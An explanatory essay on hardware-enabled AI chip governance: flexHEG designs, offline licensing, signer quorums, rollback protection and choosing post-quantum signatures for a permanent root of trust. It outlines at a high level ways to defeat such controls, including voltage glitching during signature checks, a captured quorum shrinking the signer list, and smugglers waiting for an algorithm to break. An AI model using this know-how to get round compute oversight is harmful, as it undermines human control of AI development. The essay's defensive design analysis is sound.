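# AI chip governance with a small fixed hardware core and updatable policy

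## What the proposals are and where they come from

AI chip governance is the attempt to use the chips that artificial intelligence runs on to control, or at least check, how people develop and use it. These chips, called accelerators, are processors built for the heavy arithmetic of AI, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centers. Training a leading model takes a huge number of accelerators and very few companies can make them, so they are an obvious place for a government to apply rules. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones since October 2022. An export rule applies when a chip is sold, but it doesn't control what the buyer then computes with it.

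Several proposals since 2024 would build enforcement mechanisms into AI chips. Some of them would put a small, permanent enforcement core in the hardware and keep the rules it enforces in signed software that authorized parties can replace. The most developed version is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David "davidad" Dalrymple described in reports from 2024 and 2025.

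### How an accelerator checks its own software

Firmware is low-level software that a device stores and runs on its own processors. An accelerator typically has several components with separate firmware (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). Manufacturers routinely replace firmware to fix faults, and they use digital signatures to keep anyone else from replacing it. A digital signature is a number computed from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. With secure boot, a device checks the firmware's signature at start-up and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid.

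The first step of that check has to sit somewhere that new firmware cannot overwrite, usually in read-only memory, whose contents are fixed at the factory. One-time fuses hold values that differ from chip to chip, such as a serial number, or that change later. Each fuse is a microscopic link that a device can alter once and never restore. An ordinary fuse starts connected and blows open, while an antifuse starts open until a high voltage connects it. Engineers call this unchangeable base a hardware root of trust, which *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) defines as the immutable and verifiable base on which all higher-level security depends.

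A signature check alone doesn't block old firmware, because last year's version has a valid signature too. Rollback protection makes the device refuse any firmware older than a stored version number, which can only go up. Suppose version 7 has a vulnerability that version 8 fixes. After the owner installs version 8 and the device raises its stored number to 8, version 7 will no longer start. If the owner never installs version 8, the device remains vulnerable indefinitely.

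The last term is the trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. It includes the permanent part of the chip and any replaceable software in which a bug could let a forbidden computation through.

### What goes wrong with hardwired rules and with firmware

Suppose a regulator wants to limit how many accelerators can work together as one cluster. The manufacturer could wire the limit into the circuits or write it into the firmware. Wiring it in has three drawbacks:

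1. The rule cannot adapt. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call it a perennial problem of governing technology that nobody can predict which rules it will eventually need. A designer guessing years ahead can safely wire in only crude limits, and even those may end up aimed at the wrong thing.
2. Nobody can repair it. A mistake that lets people around the rule, or that blocks harmless work, lasts as long as the chip does.
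3. Changing the rule means changing the chips, and by Petrie and Aarne's estimate a new hardware feature needs roughly four to eight years to displace the accelerators without it at the frontier of AI development.

Firmware escapes all three, and it can go onto chips that customers already own. Its own drawbacks are about who controls it:

1. Whoever holds the signing key can replace the rule. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, lists two ways for an attacker to get that power: stealing the key, or getting an employee of the chip manufacturer to slip in a backdoor.
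2. The signer can also withhold things. If a chip needs a fresh signature every few months to keep running, the signer can stop a smuggler's chips by doing nothing, and can stop anyone else's the same way.
3. The owner can decline to update, or can go back to an older signed version with a known hole if the stored version number allows it.
4. An attacker with the chip on a bench can defeat the signature check. The most common method, according to Petrie and Aarne, is to load altered firmware and disturb the supply voltage at the exact moment when the chip checks the signature. On a chip without defenses against this, the check can wrongly pass.

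Better hardware helps against the voltage trick and the old firmware, but not against a stolen key or a signer who abuses a legitimate one, since in both cases the signature is valid. The usual answer is a quorum, a rule that an update counts only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. A quorum depends on institutions as much as on engineering, because hardware cannot make the *n* parties independent of one another.

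### Three layers

In this design, a sealed casing encloses the accelerator and its memory. An interlock on the path for data and instructions in and out of the casing can watch or block what passes. A small auxiliary computer, the guarantee processor, sits beside the interlock. The bottom layer, the fixed core, is everything here that no update can alter: the casing and its sensors, the circuits of the interlock and the guarantee processor, the start-up code in read-only memory, and the fuses. The guarantee processor's software runs on the core and determines what the accelerator is doing and whether the rules allow it. The software reads the rules' numbers and names from a parameter file. To enforce a limit of 10^26 arithmetic operations per training run, for example, the software counts operations across all the chips in the run, while the core checks signatures and can cut the data path.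 The figure 10^26 is stored as a parameter.

People confuse these layers because "the rule in the chip" could mean any of them, but anyone approving a change needs to know which layer it affects. Raising the limit to 10^27 changes one number. Changing how operations are counted, for example because developers have found a way to split one large run into several small ones, requires new software. Fixing a fault in the circuits that check signatures requires new chips. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest requiring a supermajority of the authorized parties to replace the whole system, and a smaller majority to change a parameter within a range agreed beforehand.

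The division between fixed and updatable parts does not match the division between hardware and firmware. The guarantee processor is hardware, but its program can be replaced, and some firmware may have to be permanent. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) note in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that any lasting restriction on future updates would need a bottom layer of firmware that no update can change.

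### Verification and enforcement

A device of this kind can be used for verification, which means proving to someone else what a chip did, and for enforcement, which means preventing the chip from doing what the rules forbid.

A flexHEG verifies computation through signed records that Petrie and colleagues call receipts. Each guarantee processor records how much computation went into a piece of data and sends the receipt along with the data. Receipts showing that three devices contributed *X*, *Y* and *Z* operations to a result can be combined into one showing *X* + *Y* + *Z*, which can then be reduced to "fewer than *L* operations in total". The other party sees only this last statement, so an AI company could show a foreign government that it had kept to a limit without revealing how it trains its models.

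For this the core needs a secret signing key that nobody can extract, trustworthy measurements, and a tamper-evident casing, which shows traces if someone opens it. The core does not need to be able to stop anything, because anyone who breaks the seal is caught at the next inspection and the penalty comes from outside the chip. Updates can also be voluntary, because each signed claim specifies which set of guarantees it refers to, and the recipient can reject claims based on outdated software.

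Enforcement requires much more of the hardware. The core must be able to halt or throttle the accelerator, and it needs a dependable clock or cycle counter if permissions are to expire. The casing must also be tamper-responsive, meaning that it permanently disables the chip before an intruder can switch off the checks. Petrie and Aarne explain that tamper evidence discourages a covert adversary, who wants to avoid discovery. An overt adversary does not care about discovery and will break the mechanism and keep using the chip unless tampering disables it. Enforcement designs also tie continued operation to regular renewal, because they cannot leave it to inspectors to deal with an owner who refuses to update. The need for a permanent core that can force new policy onto an unwilling owner therefore comes almost entirely from enforcement.

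One of the main disagreements in the field is whether enforcement is worth that trade-off. The argument for enforcement is that some actors are indifferent to punishment and others are too powerful to punish. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) adds that a penalty after an AI catastrophe might come too late to matter. However, Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide system for controlling computation would have significant potential for abuse, whereas devices that only verify would give states no new coercive power. They also think that states may see a binding ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty.

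Petrie and colleagues describe a middle ground called binding commitments, in which an owner voluntarily puts a rule on its own chips and cannot remove it for a set period. Others can check that the rule is there. Although the owner chooses the rule, the hardware must still be good enough to enforce it against the owner, so a binding commitment needs an enforcement-grade core.

### From export licenses to flexHEG

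The idea grew out of export controls. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs them, had asked for technical mechanisms to support its rules, and two American research organizations published responses in January 2024.

The first proposal was *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, released it in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The report proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date and, where the rules required one, it had a current operating license, meaning a signed permission that expires. A regulator could then change export policy through a software update. The report therefore already outlined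 the division between fixed hardware and changeable rules. CNAS acknowledged that the commercial versions of these security features are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

The second was a RAND working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. The commercial motive, given in its subtitle, is that technical solutions would exempt chips from export classifications that otherwise cover them. Petrie credits both groups with Offline Licensing, in which a chip works only while it has an up-to-date digital license. RAND's paper also described "Fixed Set", which ties an accelerator to a limited group of others so that nobody can assemble the chips into a larger cluster.

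Neither group had worked out a licensing design in detail. Petrie did so in spring 2024, looking for the simplest version that might run on accelerators already in use. After secure boot, the chip checks its memory for a license that names that chip, has a higher number than any license used before, and carries the regulator's signature. It records the number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work. The meter counts down with every clock cycle, and at zero the chip halts until it finds another license. The required security features are common, and Nvidia's documentation implies that its H100 accelerator has them.

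The example license in the paper allows 10^15 clock cycles, which is about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Petrie suggests recording used licenses in spare fuses, of which a chip might have only tens or hundreds. If each license burns one fuse, a hundred fuses would last about two years. Larger licenses would make the fuses last longer, but a chip could then keep running for longer after the regulator stopped issuing licenses.

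In this firmware-only design, the chip identifies the regulator by a public key stored in firmware that the manufacturer signs. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could therefore change which regulator controls the chip by replacing that public key. Petrie offered the scheme as a stopgap whose license format could carry over to better-protected hardware later.

The flexHEG documents of August 2024 were more ambitious. The memo, which names no authors, set two requirements. First, there must be no technically viable way to bypass the check without leaving the device permanently inoperable, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering. Second, decision-makers must have maximum flexibility "without retooling the hardware", so the memo proposed a general-purpose processor on the device instead of a fixed list of tests. It sketched four groups of components: the processor, the inputs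 through which it monitors the accelerator, the tamper detection with its self-disabling mechanism, and a power source that keeps the protections active when the device is unplugged.

Petrie and colleagues' interim report, dated 23 August 2024, turned this into an architecture. Every change to the guarantee processor's firmware would need a quorum of signatures, and the chip would stop unless its owner installed updates regularly, for example every three months. The team worried that a captured quorum could use the compulsory updates to impose ever more intrusive rules, so they proposed a baseline ruleset to which a device may always fall back. This would be a simple permanent policy, such as a maximum cluster size and nothing else. They also preferred to put the guarantee processor on a separate chip, because outsiders can inspect a small open-source chip more easily than a block inside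 a proprietary one.

A three-part report followed in April 2025, commissioned by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. In the overview, Petrie and colleagues credit the original concept to Dalrymple, whose version included permanent limits on what later rules could require. They judge central features of that concept probably infeasible for early devices, and treat enforced rulesets as only one way to configure a flexHEG, with pure verification as the main alternative. The second part, by Petrie and Aarne, sets out 25 technical requirements and compares ways of meeting them, from software on today's machines to circuits built into new accelerators. The third, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), covers what states would need before they could trust such devices, and which security problems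 the devices might then help solve.

These documents come from a small group of people. Aarne worked on both the CNAS report and flexHEG, and Petrie on both the firmware design and flexHEG. The interim report lists Ammann and Dalrymple, two of the 2025 assessment's four authors, as staff of ARIA, the agency that funded the assessment. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent documents would be. The places where they scale the concept back are stronger evidence, because its originator put his name to a report that does so.

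### Later proposals

Later work has mostly taken up parts of the design. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) covers chips that report their location, which could show that nobody has diverted them to a restricted buyer, and limits on how many accelerators an owner can connect. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes replacing the core's single guarded processor with thousands of redundant and varied security blocks spread throughout the accelerator, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. The basic version can only permit or refuse operation, though the paper suggests that authorization could later require several independent parties to agree.

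*Resourced Authority* (2026) moves the policy decision off the chip altogether. The hardware enforces a signed license that specifies a model, a budget, a time window and a policy, and halts when the budget or the time runs out. People decide whether to renew the license, which includes judging whether any harm has occurred. The paper concludes that whoever holds the license-signing key is the governing authority, so custody of the key is a basic assumption of the scheme rather than an implementation detail.

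*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects to kill switches because a full shutdown also disrupts harmless work on the same system. It proposes a chip that runs at full speed by default and slows AI work only when necessary. It also cites recent surveys of the field, which found that enforcement mechanisms in particular remain largely policy proposals rather than designs a chip company could build. That finding applies as much to flexHEG as to competing proposals.

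By contrast, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya et al., 2026) proposes giving the parties to an agreement raw evidence of how a cluster used its computing power, without any processor that all sides have to trust. This method could support verification but could not stop a forbidden training run. If it works well enough for treaties, the permanent core must be justified by enforcement alone.

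## Deciding which parts must never change

A chip that enforces rules against its owner needs a part that no update can change, and every mistake in that part lasts as long as the chip. Mistakes are common in this kind of code. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to scan three open-source projects that design roots of trust or write firmware for them. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of the findings as previously unknown security bugs. The number of distinct bugs is probably smaller, because the count includes repeated scans of the same code. Some of the findings are also absent safeguards that matter only if an attacker can already do something else, such as tamper with the hardware. At least 37 of the 64 were in software that an update can replace, but the scans also covered circuit designs and fixed start-up code, where an update cannot remove a flaw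 from chips already made.

### Two questions for every function

A designer can put two questions to each function of the device:

1. Could an update to it void the guarantee?
2. If it turns out to be wrong, can anyone repair the device without changing it?

A yes to the first is a reason to fix the function in hardware. A no to the second is a reason not to.

The guarantee is that the accelerator runs only under policy that the required parties have signed. It doesn't cover whether the policy is good. If it did, the answer to the first question would always be yes, since the signers could approve a ruleset that permits everything.

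The table is for a device that enforces rules, not one that only verifies.

| Function | Could an update void the guarantee? | If wrong, repairable without changing it? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First boot code | Yes, it runs before any check | No | Fixed, and very short |
| Signature check | Yes, a new check could accept anything | No | Fixed, with two algorithms |
| Signers' keys or key hashes | Yes, an attacker's key could join the list | Only with spare keys already on the chip | Original keys and spares fixed; changes only within fixed limits |
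| Version counter | Yes, lowering it readmits old software | Not if it is too high | Fixed so that it only rises, one step at a time |
| Clock | Yes, turning it back revives expired permissions | Mostly, by issuing longer or shorter permissions | Fixed |
| Random number source | Yes, predictable numbers give away encryption keys | Partly, software can mix in other data | Fixed; software may add to its output but not replace it |
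| Device secret key | Yes, whoever sets it can impersonate the chip | No | Fixed, and hidden from software |
| Circuit that blocks the accelerator | Yes, it could stop blocking | No | Fixed |
| Tamper response | Yes, an update could switch it off | No, and a false alarm can destroy the chip | Fixed, and separate from the guarantee processor |
| Workload measurement | Yes for the wiring, no for the interpretation | No for a missing signal, yes for a misread one | Fixed wiring, interpretation in policy |
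| Rule logic | No, the signers approved the change | No | Policy |
| Rule parameters | No, for the same reason | No | Policy |

The last two rows are easy to decide. The two answers conflict for boot code, the signature check, the device secret, the blocking circuit and the tamper response. The usual solution is to split the function in two and make only the smaller part permanent.

OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust that ships in Chromebooks, makes only a small part of its boot code permanent. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the code in read-only memory does minimal setup, checks the signature on the next stage and jumps to it. That second stage checks the owner's firmware, limits what the firmware can touch and handles changes of owner. If the second stage has a mistake, the company that created the chip can sign a new version.

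The blocking circuit also has a fixed part and an updatable part. The fixed part can be as simple as a gate that closes unless the guarantee processor keeps sending it a signal, while software decides when to stop sending. New software can correct a bad decision but cannot fix a gate that sticks open. Measurement has a similar limit, because an update can change how the software interprets the signals it receives but cannot add the wiring to receive new ones.

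The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is an established method for handling the device secret, and Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-center chips, uses it. MacDonald and colleagues explain that DICE combines a secret unique to the device with a hash of the firmware, a short number computed from the firmware file. The chip derives its signing keys from the result, so different firmware gets different keys. Suppose a bug in version 7 leaks that version's key. After the owner installs version 8, the chip has a new key, and everyone else can stop accepting the old one. This works only if version 7 never had access to the underlying secret, which no update can replace. Because that secret is just a random number, the chip can also use it later with a different signature algorithm. Someone still has to vouch that the new key belongs to a genuine chip, so it would help if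 the manufacturer certified keys for more than one algorithm at the factory.

The version counter can go wrong by rising too far as well as by falling. If one update pushes it to its maximum, by mistake or out of malice, the chip can never accept another update. Allowing each update to raise the counter by only one step removes most of that danger. A counter with 64 fuses that burns one per step would last 16 years with an update every three months.

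Clock errors are easier to tolerate because the signers can compensate by changing how long permissions last. A cycle counter is simpler than a clock, but Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner can leave the chip idle and save up permitted use for later.

The tamper response is the most uncomfortable part in the table to make permanent, because no update can then correct a sensor that is too sensitive. Petrie and colleagues nevertheless keep the detection and response mechanisms entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely. Letting updates reach these mechanisms would be worse, because anyone with enough signing keys could destroy every chip at once.

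### What nobody can change and what a quorum can change

Requiring a quorum to change a function protects it from a thief with one stolen key just as well as making it unchangeable would. But a quorum can still change the function over the objections of a country it has outvoted, so the difference matters a great deal to that country.

The chip's wiring determines whether the quorum can change a part. If software that the quorum approves can write to a memory cell, the quorum controls that cell, even if it is described as permanent in the specification. To prevent the quorum from changing something, the designer has to leave out any path by which the guarantee processor's program could alter it. Fuses are a useful intermediate case, since a quorum can burn one but can't restore it.

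By this standard, the 2025 flexHEG design fixes less than its description suggests. Petrie and Aarne require a device to accept an update only if enough "pre-specified stakeholders" have authorized it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* specifies that the approvers' public keys go into the guarantee processor during assembly. But Petrie and Aarne also let an update change who can approve later updates and how many votes they need, so the factory list binds only the first update. In their sample code, the list of signers and the number of votes required, *k*, are both ordinary inputs that an update can rewrite.

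Suppose seven states hold keys and an update needs five signatures. Five states sign an update that removes the other two as keyholders and lowers the requirement to three signatures. Three of those five then sign an update that leaves only themselves as keyholders and requires two signatures, and two of those three sign one that leaves a single state. Each update is valid under the rule in force when it arrives, and after the third, one state controls every chip. The first five could also have given one state control in a single update. The design in the 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues already allowed each update to change the voters and the number of votes required, and the report listed the implications among its questions for future work.

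Requiring every party to sign would stop this, because no party could lose its vote without agreeing to it. *International Security Applications* requires unanimity for new rules in its basic configuration. But a device that needs *k* of *n* signatures can tolerate losing only *n* − *k* keys, which is two in the example above and none under unanimity. If the list is also fixed, one lost key means that the chips never get new rules.

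As a compromise between a fixed list and an open one, the fixed code could let the list of signers change but enforce a minimum value of *k*, or require more signatures to change the signers than to change the rules. The next update can abolish any such threshold that isn't in the fixed code, including the ones Petrie and Aarne suggest. The fixed code could also let each party replace only its own key, by signing the new key with the old one. This would keep membership constant while keys change, but it wouldn't help a party that has lost its key, and a thief could use a stolen key to install a new one.

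I would rank these options differently depending on who the signers are, but if they are rival states, a fixed minimum *k* looks like the least any of them should accept.

### The signature algorithm

All of these arrangements assume that nobody can forge a signature. Anyone who could forge one would not need to steal a key or assemble a quorum, so the signature algorithm is the hardest function to assign to either the fixed core or the updatable part.

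Suppose the fixed code checks updates with algorithm A, and an attacker breaks A. The attacker can then sign software that permits everything, and the chip will accept it. Only replacing the chip would fix this. If the legitimate signers added a stronger algorithm, B, to a later stage of start-up, the attacker could forge a version of that stage without B, and the fixed code would still accept it because its A signature would be valid.

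If an update can replace signature algorithm A with B, that update must be signed with A, because the chip can't check any other kind of signature. The switch succeeds if the chip installs the update before anyone breaks A. An attacker who breaks A first can sign their own replacement, choosing an algorithm and key that lock everyone else out.

An adversarial owner, such as a smuggler, can store chips in a warehouse without installing B and wait until A is broken. Expiring licenses keep the chips from running in the meantime, but they leave A in place, and once A is broken the smuggler can forge a license as easily as an update. A replaceable algorithm therefore protects only chips whose owners install the replacement before the original is broken.

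Smuggled chips become less useful while the smuggler waits. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. So the first algorithm has to stay secure for at least several years, and longer if large numbers of old chips still matter.

#### The December 2026 announcement

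Anyone choosing that algorithm has less reason than before to trust the older ones. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each of them, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws are mathematical, so better code would not remove them. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which specify newer algorithms that should resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

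Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) doesn't specify whether the weaknesses include RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, which chips have long used to check firmware, or how much work an attack would take, so it doesn't establish that today's secure boot is broken. But it recommends moving to the new standards, which a chip can't do if its read-only memory contains only an older algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all design accelerators, were among the eight companies that backed a faster migration in the statement.

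In 2025, Petrie and Aarne recommended quantum-resistant signatures for updates but did not choose a specific scheme. NIST's standards for these signatures have two main foundations, hash functions and lattices.

#### Hash-based signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, often 256 bits long. Finding a file that produces a given number is infeasible. In the simplest hash-based signature scheme, which Leslie Lamport devised in the 1970s, the signer picks two secret random numbers for each of the 256 bits, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hashes of all 512. To sign a file, the signer hashes it and reveals the secret that matches each bit of the result. Anyone can hash the revealed secrets and compare the results with the published hashes. To sign a different file, a forger would need at least one secret that the signer held back, and would have to reverse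 the hash function to get it.

Each set of secrets can safely be used for only one signature, because a second signature would reveal more of the secrets and a forger could combine the two. Practical schemes therefore join many one-time keys in a tree of hashes, so that one short number at the top serves as the public key for all of them.

LMS, one such scheme, is stateful, so the signer must record which one-time keys it has used. SLH-DSA, called SPHINCS+ in older documents, is stateless and needs no such record, but its signatures are large. The smallest in the 2024 standard takes 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. *To Be, or Not to Be Stateful* proposes hardware that handles both kinds, so that a designer can choose between them for each application.

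For chip governance, stateless signatures such as SLH-DSA look safer. With a stateful scheme such as LMS, a ministry that restores its signing machine from a backup could reuse a one-time key without noticing. If each operating license names one chip, weekly licenses for a million accelerators would also use up an LMS tree of 2^20 keys in about a week. LMS can stack trees to get more keys, but with SLH-DSA the signer doesn't have to keep track of which keys have been used. The extra eight kilobytes in an SLH-DSA signature hardly matter for a firmware update.

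*Accelerating SLH-DSA* describes hash-based signatures as a "conservative" choice for firmware checks, because their security depends only on the hash function. This argument is even stronger for a fixed core. Signature schemes generally sign a hash of the firmware, as Petrie and Aarne's sample code does with the hash function SHA-256, so someone who could make a second firmware file with the same hash could reuse the original signature. The chip's security therefore depends on a hash function whichever signature algorithm it uses, and a hash-based signature adds no second mathematical problem that might turn out to be easy to solve.

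#### Lattice-based signatures

Lattice schemes rely on the difficulty of problems such as finding short vectors in a regular grid of points with hundreds of dimensions. ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, has signatures of 2,420 bytes in its smallest version. It signs far faster than SLH-DSA but is more complicated. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) counts 49 algorithms in the standard, though a chip that only checks signatures needs only some of them. The same work produced a verified implementation, so the complexity is manageable, but a mistake in read-only memory still could not be corrected.

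In summer 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a newer lattice signature scheme that NIST was evaluating. Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can check it. HAWK depends on a different lattice problem from ML-DSA, and the result is not evidence of a weakness in ML-DSA, but it does suggest caution about making a young scheme permanent. Anthropic has also published papers on lattice cryptography that the December statement calls unrelated to the new weaknesses. A designer should find out what specialists think of those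 papers before committing a lattice scheme to read-only memory.

Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks that AI could hardly have become good at breaking cryptography at a better time, since the world is switching algorithms anyway. That is reassuring for software, which can be updated, but the fixed core of a chip made during the switch keeps whichever algorithm looked best when it went to the factory. Green makes an exception for the possibility that we live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not. Hash-based signatures would still work there, because they need only one-way functions.

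Hash-based signatures therefore suit the fixed check on updates, while lattice schemes suit jobs in replaceable software. Those jobs include signing the chip's own reports, where speed matters, and agreeing on encryption keys with other chips, which hash-based signatures can't do. If someone breaks a lattice scheme, the signers can send out a replacement signed with a hash-based scheme that is still secure.

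#### Two algorithms and spare keys

A chip can also require two valid signatures from different algorithms before it accepts an update, so a forger has to break both. Accepting either signature would make the chip weaker than using one algorithm alone, since an attacker could break whichever was easier. The second algorithm adds less protection against mathematical attacks than it might appear to, because both signatures usually cover a hash of the same firmware, and breaking that hash could defeat both. It helps more against coding mistakes and key theft, because a mistake in one check doesn't let an attacker past the other, and a thief needs two keys, which the signers can keep in different places. However, the second check makes the fixed code longer, and a bug that makes either check reject valid signatures blocks every future update.

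Spare key slots let a signer switch to a new key if the old one is lost or stolen. The manufacturer stores several public keys for each signer, and burning a fuse retires one whose private key has been lost or stolen. Seven signers with four keys each would need 28 fuses and, at 32 bytes per key or key hash, 896 bytes of storage. The spares have to be on the chip before it leaves the factory, because an attacker might be able to add their own key to a slot that can be filled later. Spares for the same algorithm don't help if that algorithm is broken, because every key that uses it fails too. A spare for another algorithm helps only if the fixed code can already check signatures made with that algorithm and can stop accepting the broken one.

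#### What OpenTitan and Caliptra support

OpenTitan, a project maintained by lowRISC, has gone furthest in this direction. According to *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan*, the read-only memory of its Earl Grey chip has contained a complete SPHINCS+ signature check since the first samples in 2024. lowRISC's *OpenTitan's transition to side-channel resilient post-quantum cryptography* confirms that the version in production chips complies with the SLH-DSA standard. The design supports using an elliptic-curve signature and SLH-DSA together.

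OpenTitan has also moved its root keys out of read-only memory, where older documentation placed them and where every chip of a given design has the same ones. According to *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*, the keys now go into one-time-programmable memory during manufacture, so different products can have different keys and the manufacturer can rotate them without redesigning the chip.

Lattice signatures needed more hardware. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC*, the project delayed a major redesign until the standards had settled, and the successor chip has larger memories and faster accelerators. lowRISC's *A side-channel-hardened hardware-accelerated implementation of ML-DSA in OpenTitan* reports that an ML-DSA implementation for future versions fits in 16 KiB of instruction memory and 32 KiB of data memory.

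Caliptra, which is closer to what an AI accelerator would need, could check LMS signatures by 2024, according to *Accelerating SLH-DSA*. The project has since designed a hardware accelerator for ML-DSA.

A particular chip may not use a check that its design supports. *Future of PQC on OpenTitan* explains that the SPHINCS+ check in Earl Grey is an option the manufacturer sets. A regulator relying on such a chip would have to require manufacturers to enable the check and test samples to confirm that they had, because a chip that left the factory with only the elliptic-curve check would look the same from outside.

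## Sizing the fixed core and showing that it is correct

Nobody can repair the fixed core after the chip leaves the factory, so someone has to show beforehand that it works. The usual standard for such a mechanism dates from 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that one of the users was hostile and could run any program. The study's answer was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. It has three requirements:

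1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. Every access goes through it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, failed all three. The hardware confined each program to its own stretch of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

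In a flexHEG, the interlock serves the second requirement, because data and instructions can enter the accelerator only through it. The first requirement is harder to meet than it was in 1972. Anderson assumed that guards and locks kept hostile users away from the machine itself, but the owner of an accelerator can take it to a laboratory.

The third requirement is there because attacking a system can't prove it secure. Hired attackers can show that a system has a flaw by breaking in, but if they fail, as Anderson pointed out, its security is unknown.

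### Why size matters more without updates

Attackers have a chip design's whole working life to find a flaw in its fixed core, and they can then exploit it on every chip still in use. They also have better tools than before, since AI agents like those MacDonald and colleagues used to find bugs in roots of trust would work just as well for an attacker who kept the bugs secret.

The risk of an exploitable flaw grows quickly with the size of the code. If there is an average of one such flaw per 10,000 lines, a rate chosen only for illustration, and flaws occur independently, a core of 2,000 lines has an 82 percent chance of containing none. A program of 100,000 lines would have ten flaws on average and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of having none. Even if better engineering cut the flaw rate tenfold, the larger program would have only a 37 percent chance of having no flaws.

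### How large existing roots of trust are

OpenTitan and Caliptra are the best guides to the size of a real core, because both publish their designs. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia established Caliptra in 2022, and an open-hardware group maintains it. The ROM sizes below come from OpenTitan's datasheets and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*. They are capacities, so the code may be smaller. The shortest instruction on these processors takes two bytes, so the maximum number of instructions is half the ROM size in bytes.

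| Design | Read-only memory | Most instructions it could hold | Memory for later, replaceable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan Earl Grey, in production | 32 KiB | 16,384 | 1 MiB of flash |
| OpenTitan Darjeeling, for building into larger chips | 32 KiB, plus 64 KiB that patches can alter | 16,384, plus 32,768 | External flash |
| OpenTitan Earl Grey 2, in development | 192 KiB | 98,304 | 2 MiB |
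| Caliptra 2.1 | 96 KiB | 49,152 | 256 KiB of instruction memory |

The Caliptra figure is uncertain because the address range beside it in the specification spans only 48 KiB. Even so, every ROM in the table holds less than half as many instructions as the operating system that Anderson judged too large, and Earl Grey's holds less than a tenth as many.

According to OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Specification*, Earl Grey's 32 KiB of ROM is enough to start the processor, protect memory, choose which firmware to boot, load new firmware from outside and shut down after an error. It also has room for a complete check of hash-based signatures. Earl Grey's successor checks lattice-based ML-DSA signatures instead and has six times as much ROM. The extra space may have other uses too, but Earl Grey shows that hash-based signatures, the more conservative scheme, don't require a large core.

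A current OpenTitan design has a small amount of permanent code outside the ROM. OpenTitan splits the start-up stage after the ROM into a replaceable section and an immutable section that derives the key identifying the chip. Anyone measuring the fixed core has to include the immutable section.

Darjeeling handles mistakes in permanent code differently, by making part of that code patchable. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* explains that the first part of the ROM can't be patched, so the designers keep it simple enough to verify fully. The second part holds start-up code that varies between chip designs, and they expect more bugs there. A signed patch in one-time-programmable memory can override at least 32 pieces of this second part, each at most 32 bytes long, and the replacement for a piece can jump to longer code.

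This is a sensible way to repair chips with a faulty start-up sequence. For governance, though, the second part counts as updatable code, because whoever signs the patches can change what it does. The patches also rely on RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, so a break in those algorithms would let an attacker change part of the ROM's behavior on every chip that accepts patches after sale. The designers left out post-quantum signatures partly because one-time memory is scarce.

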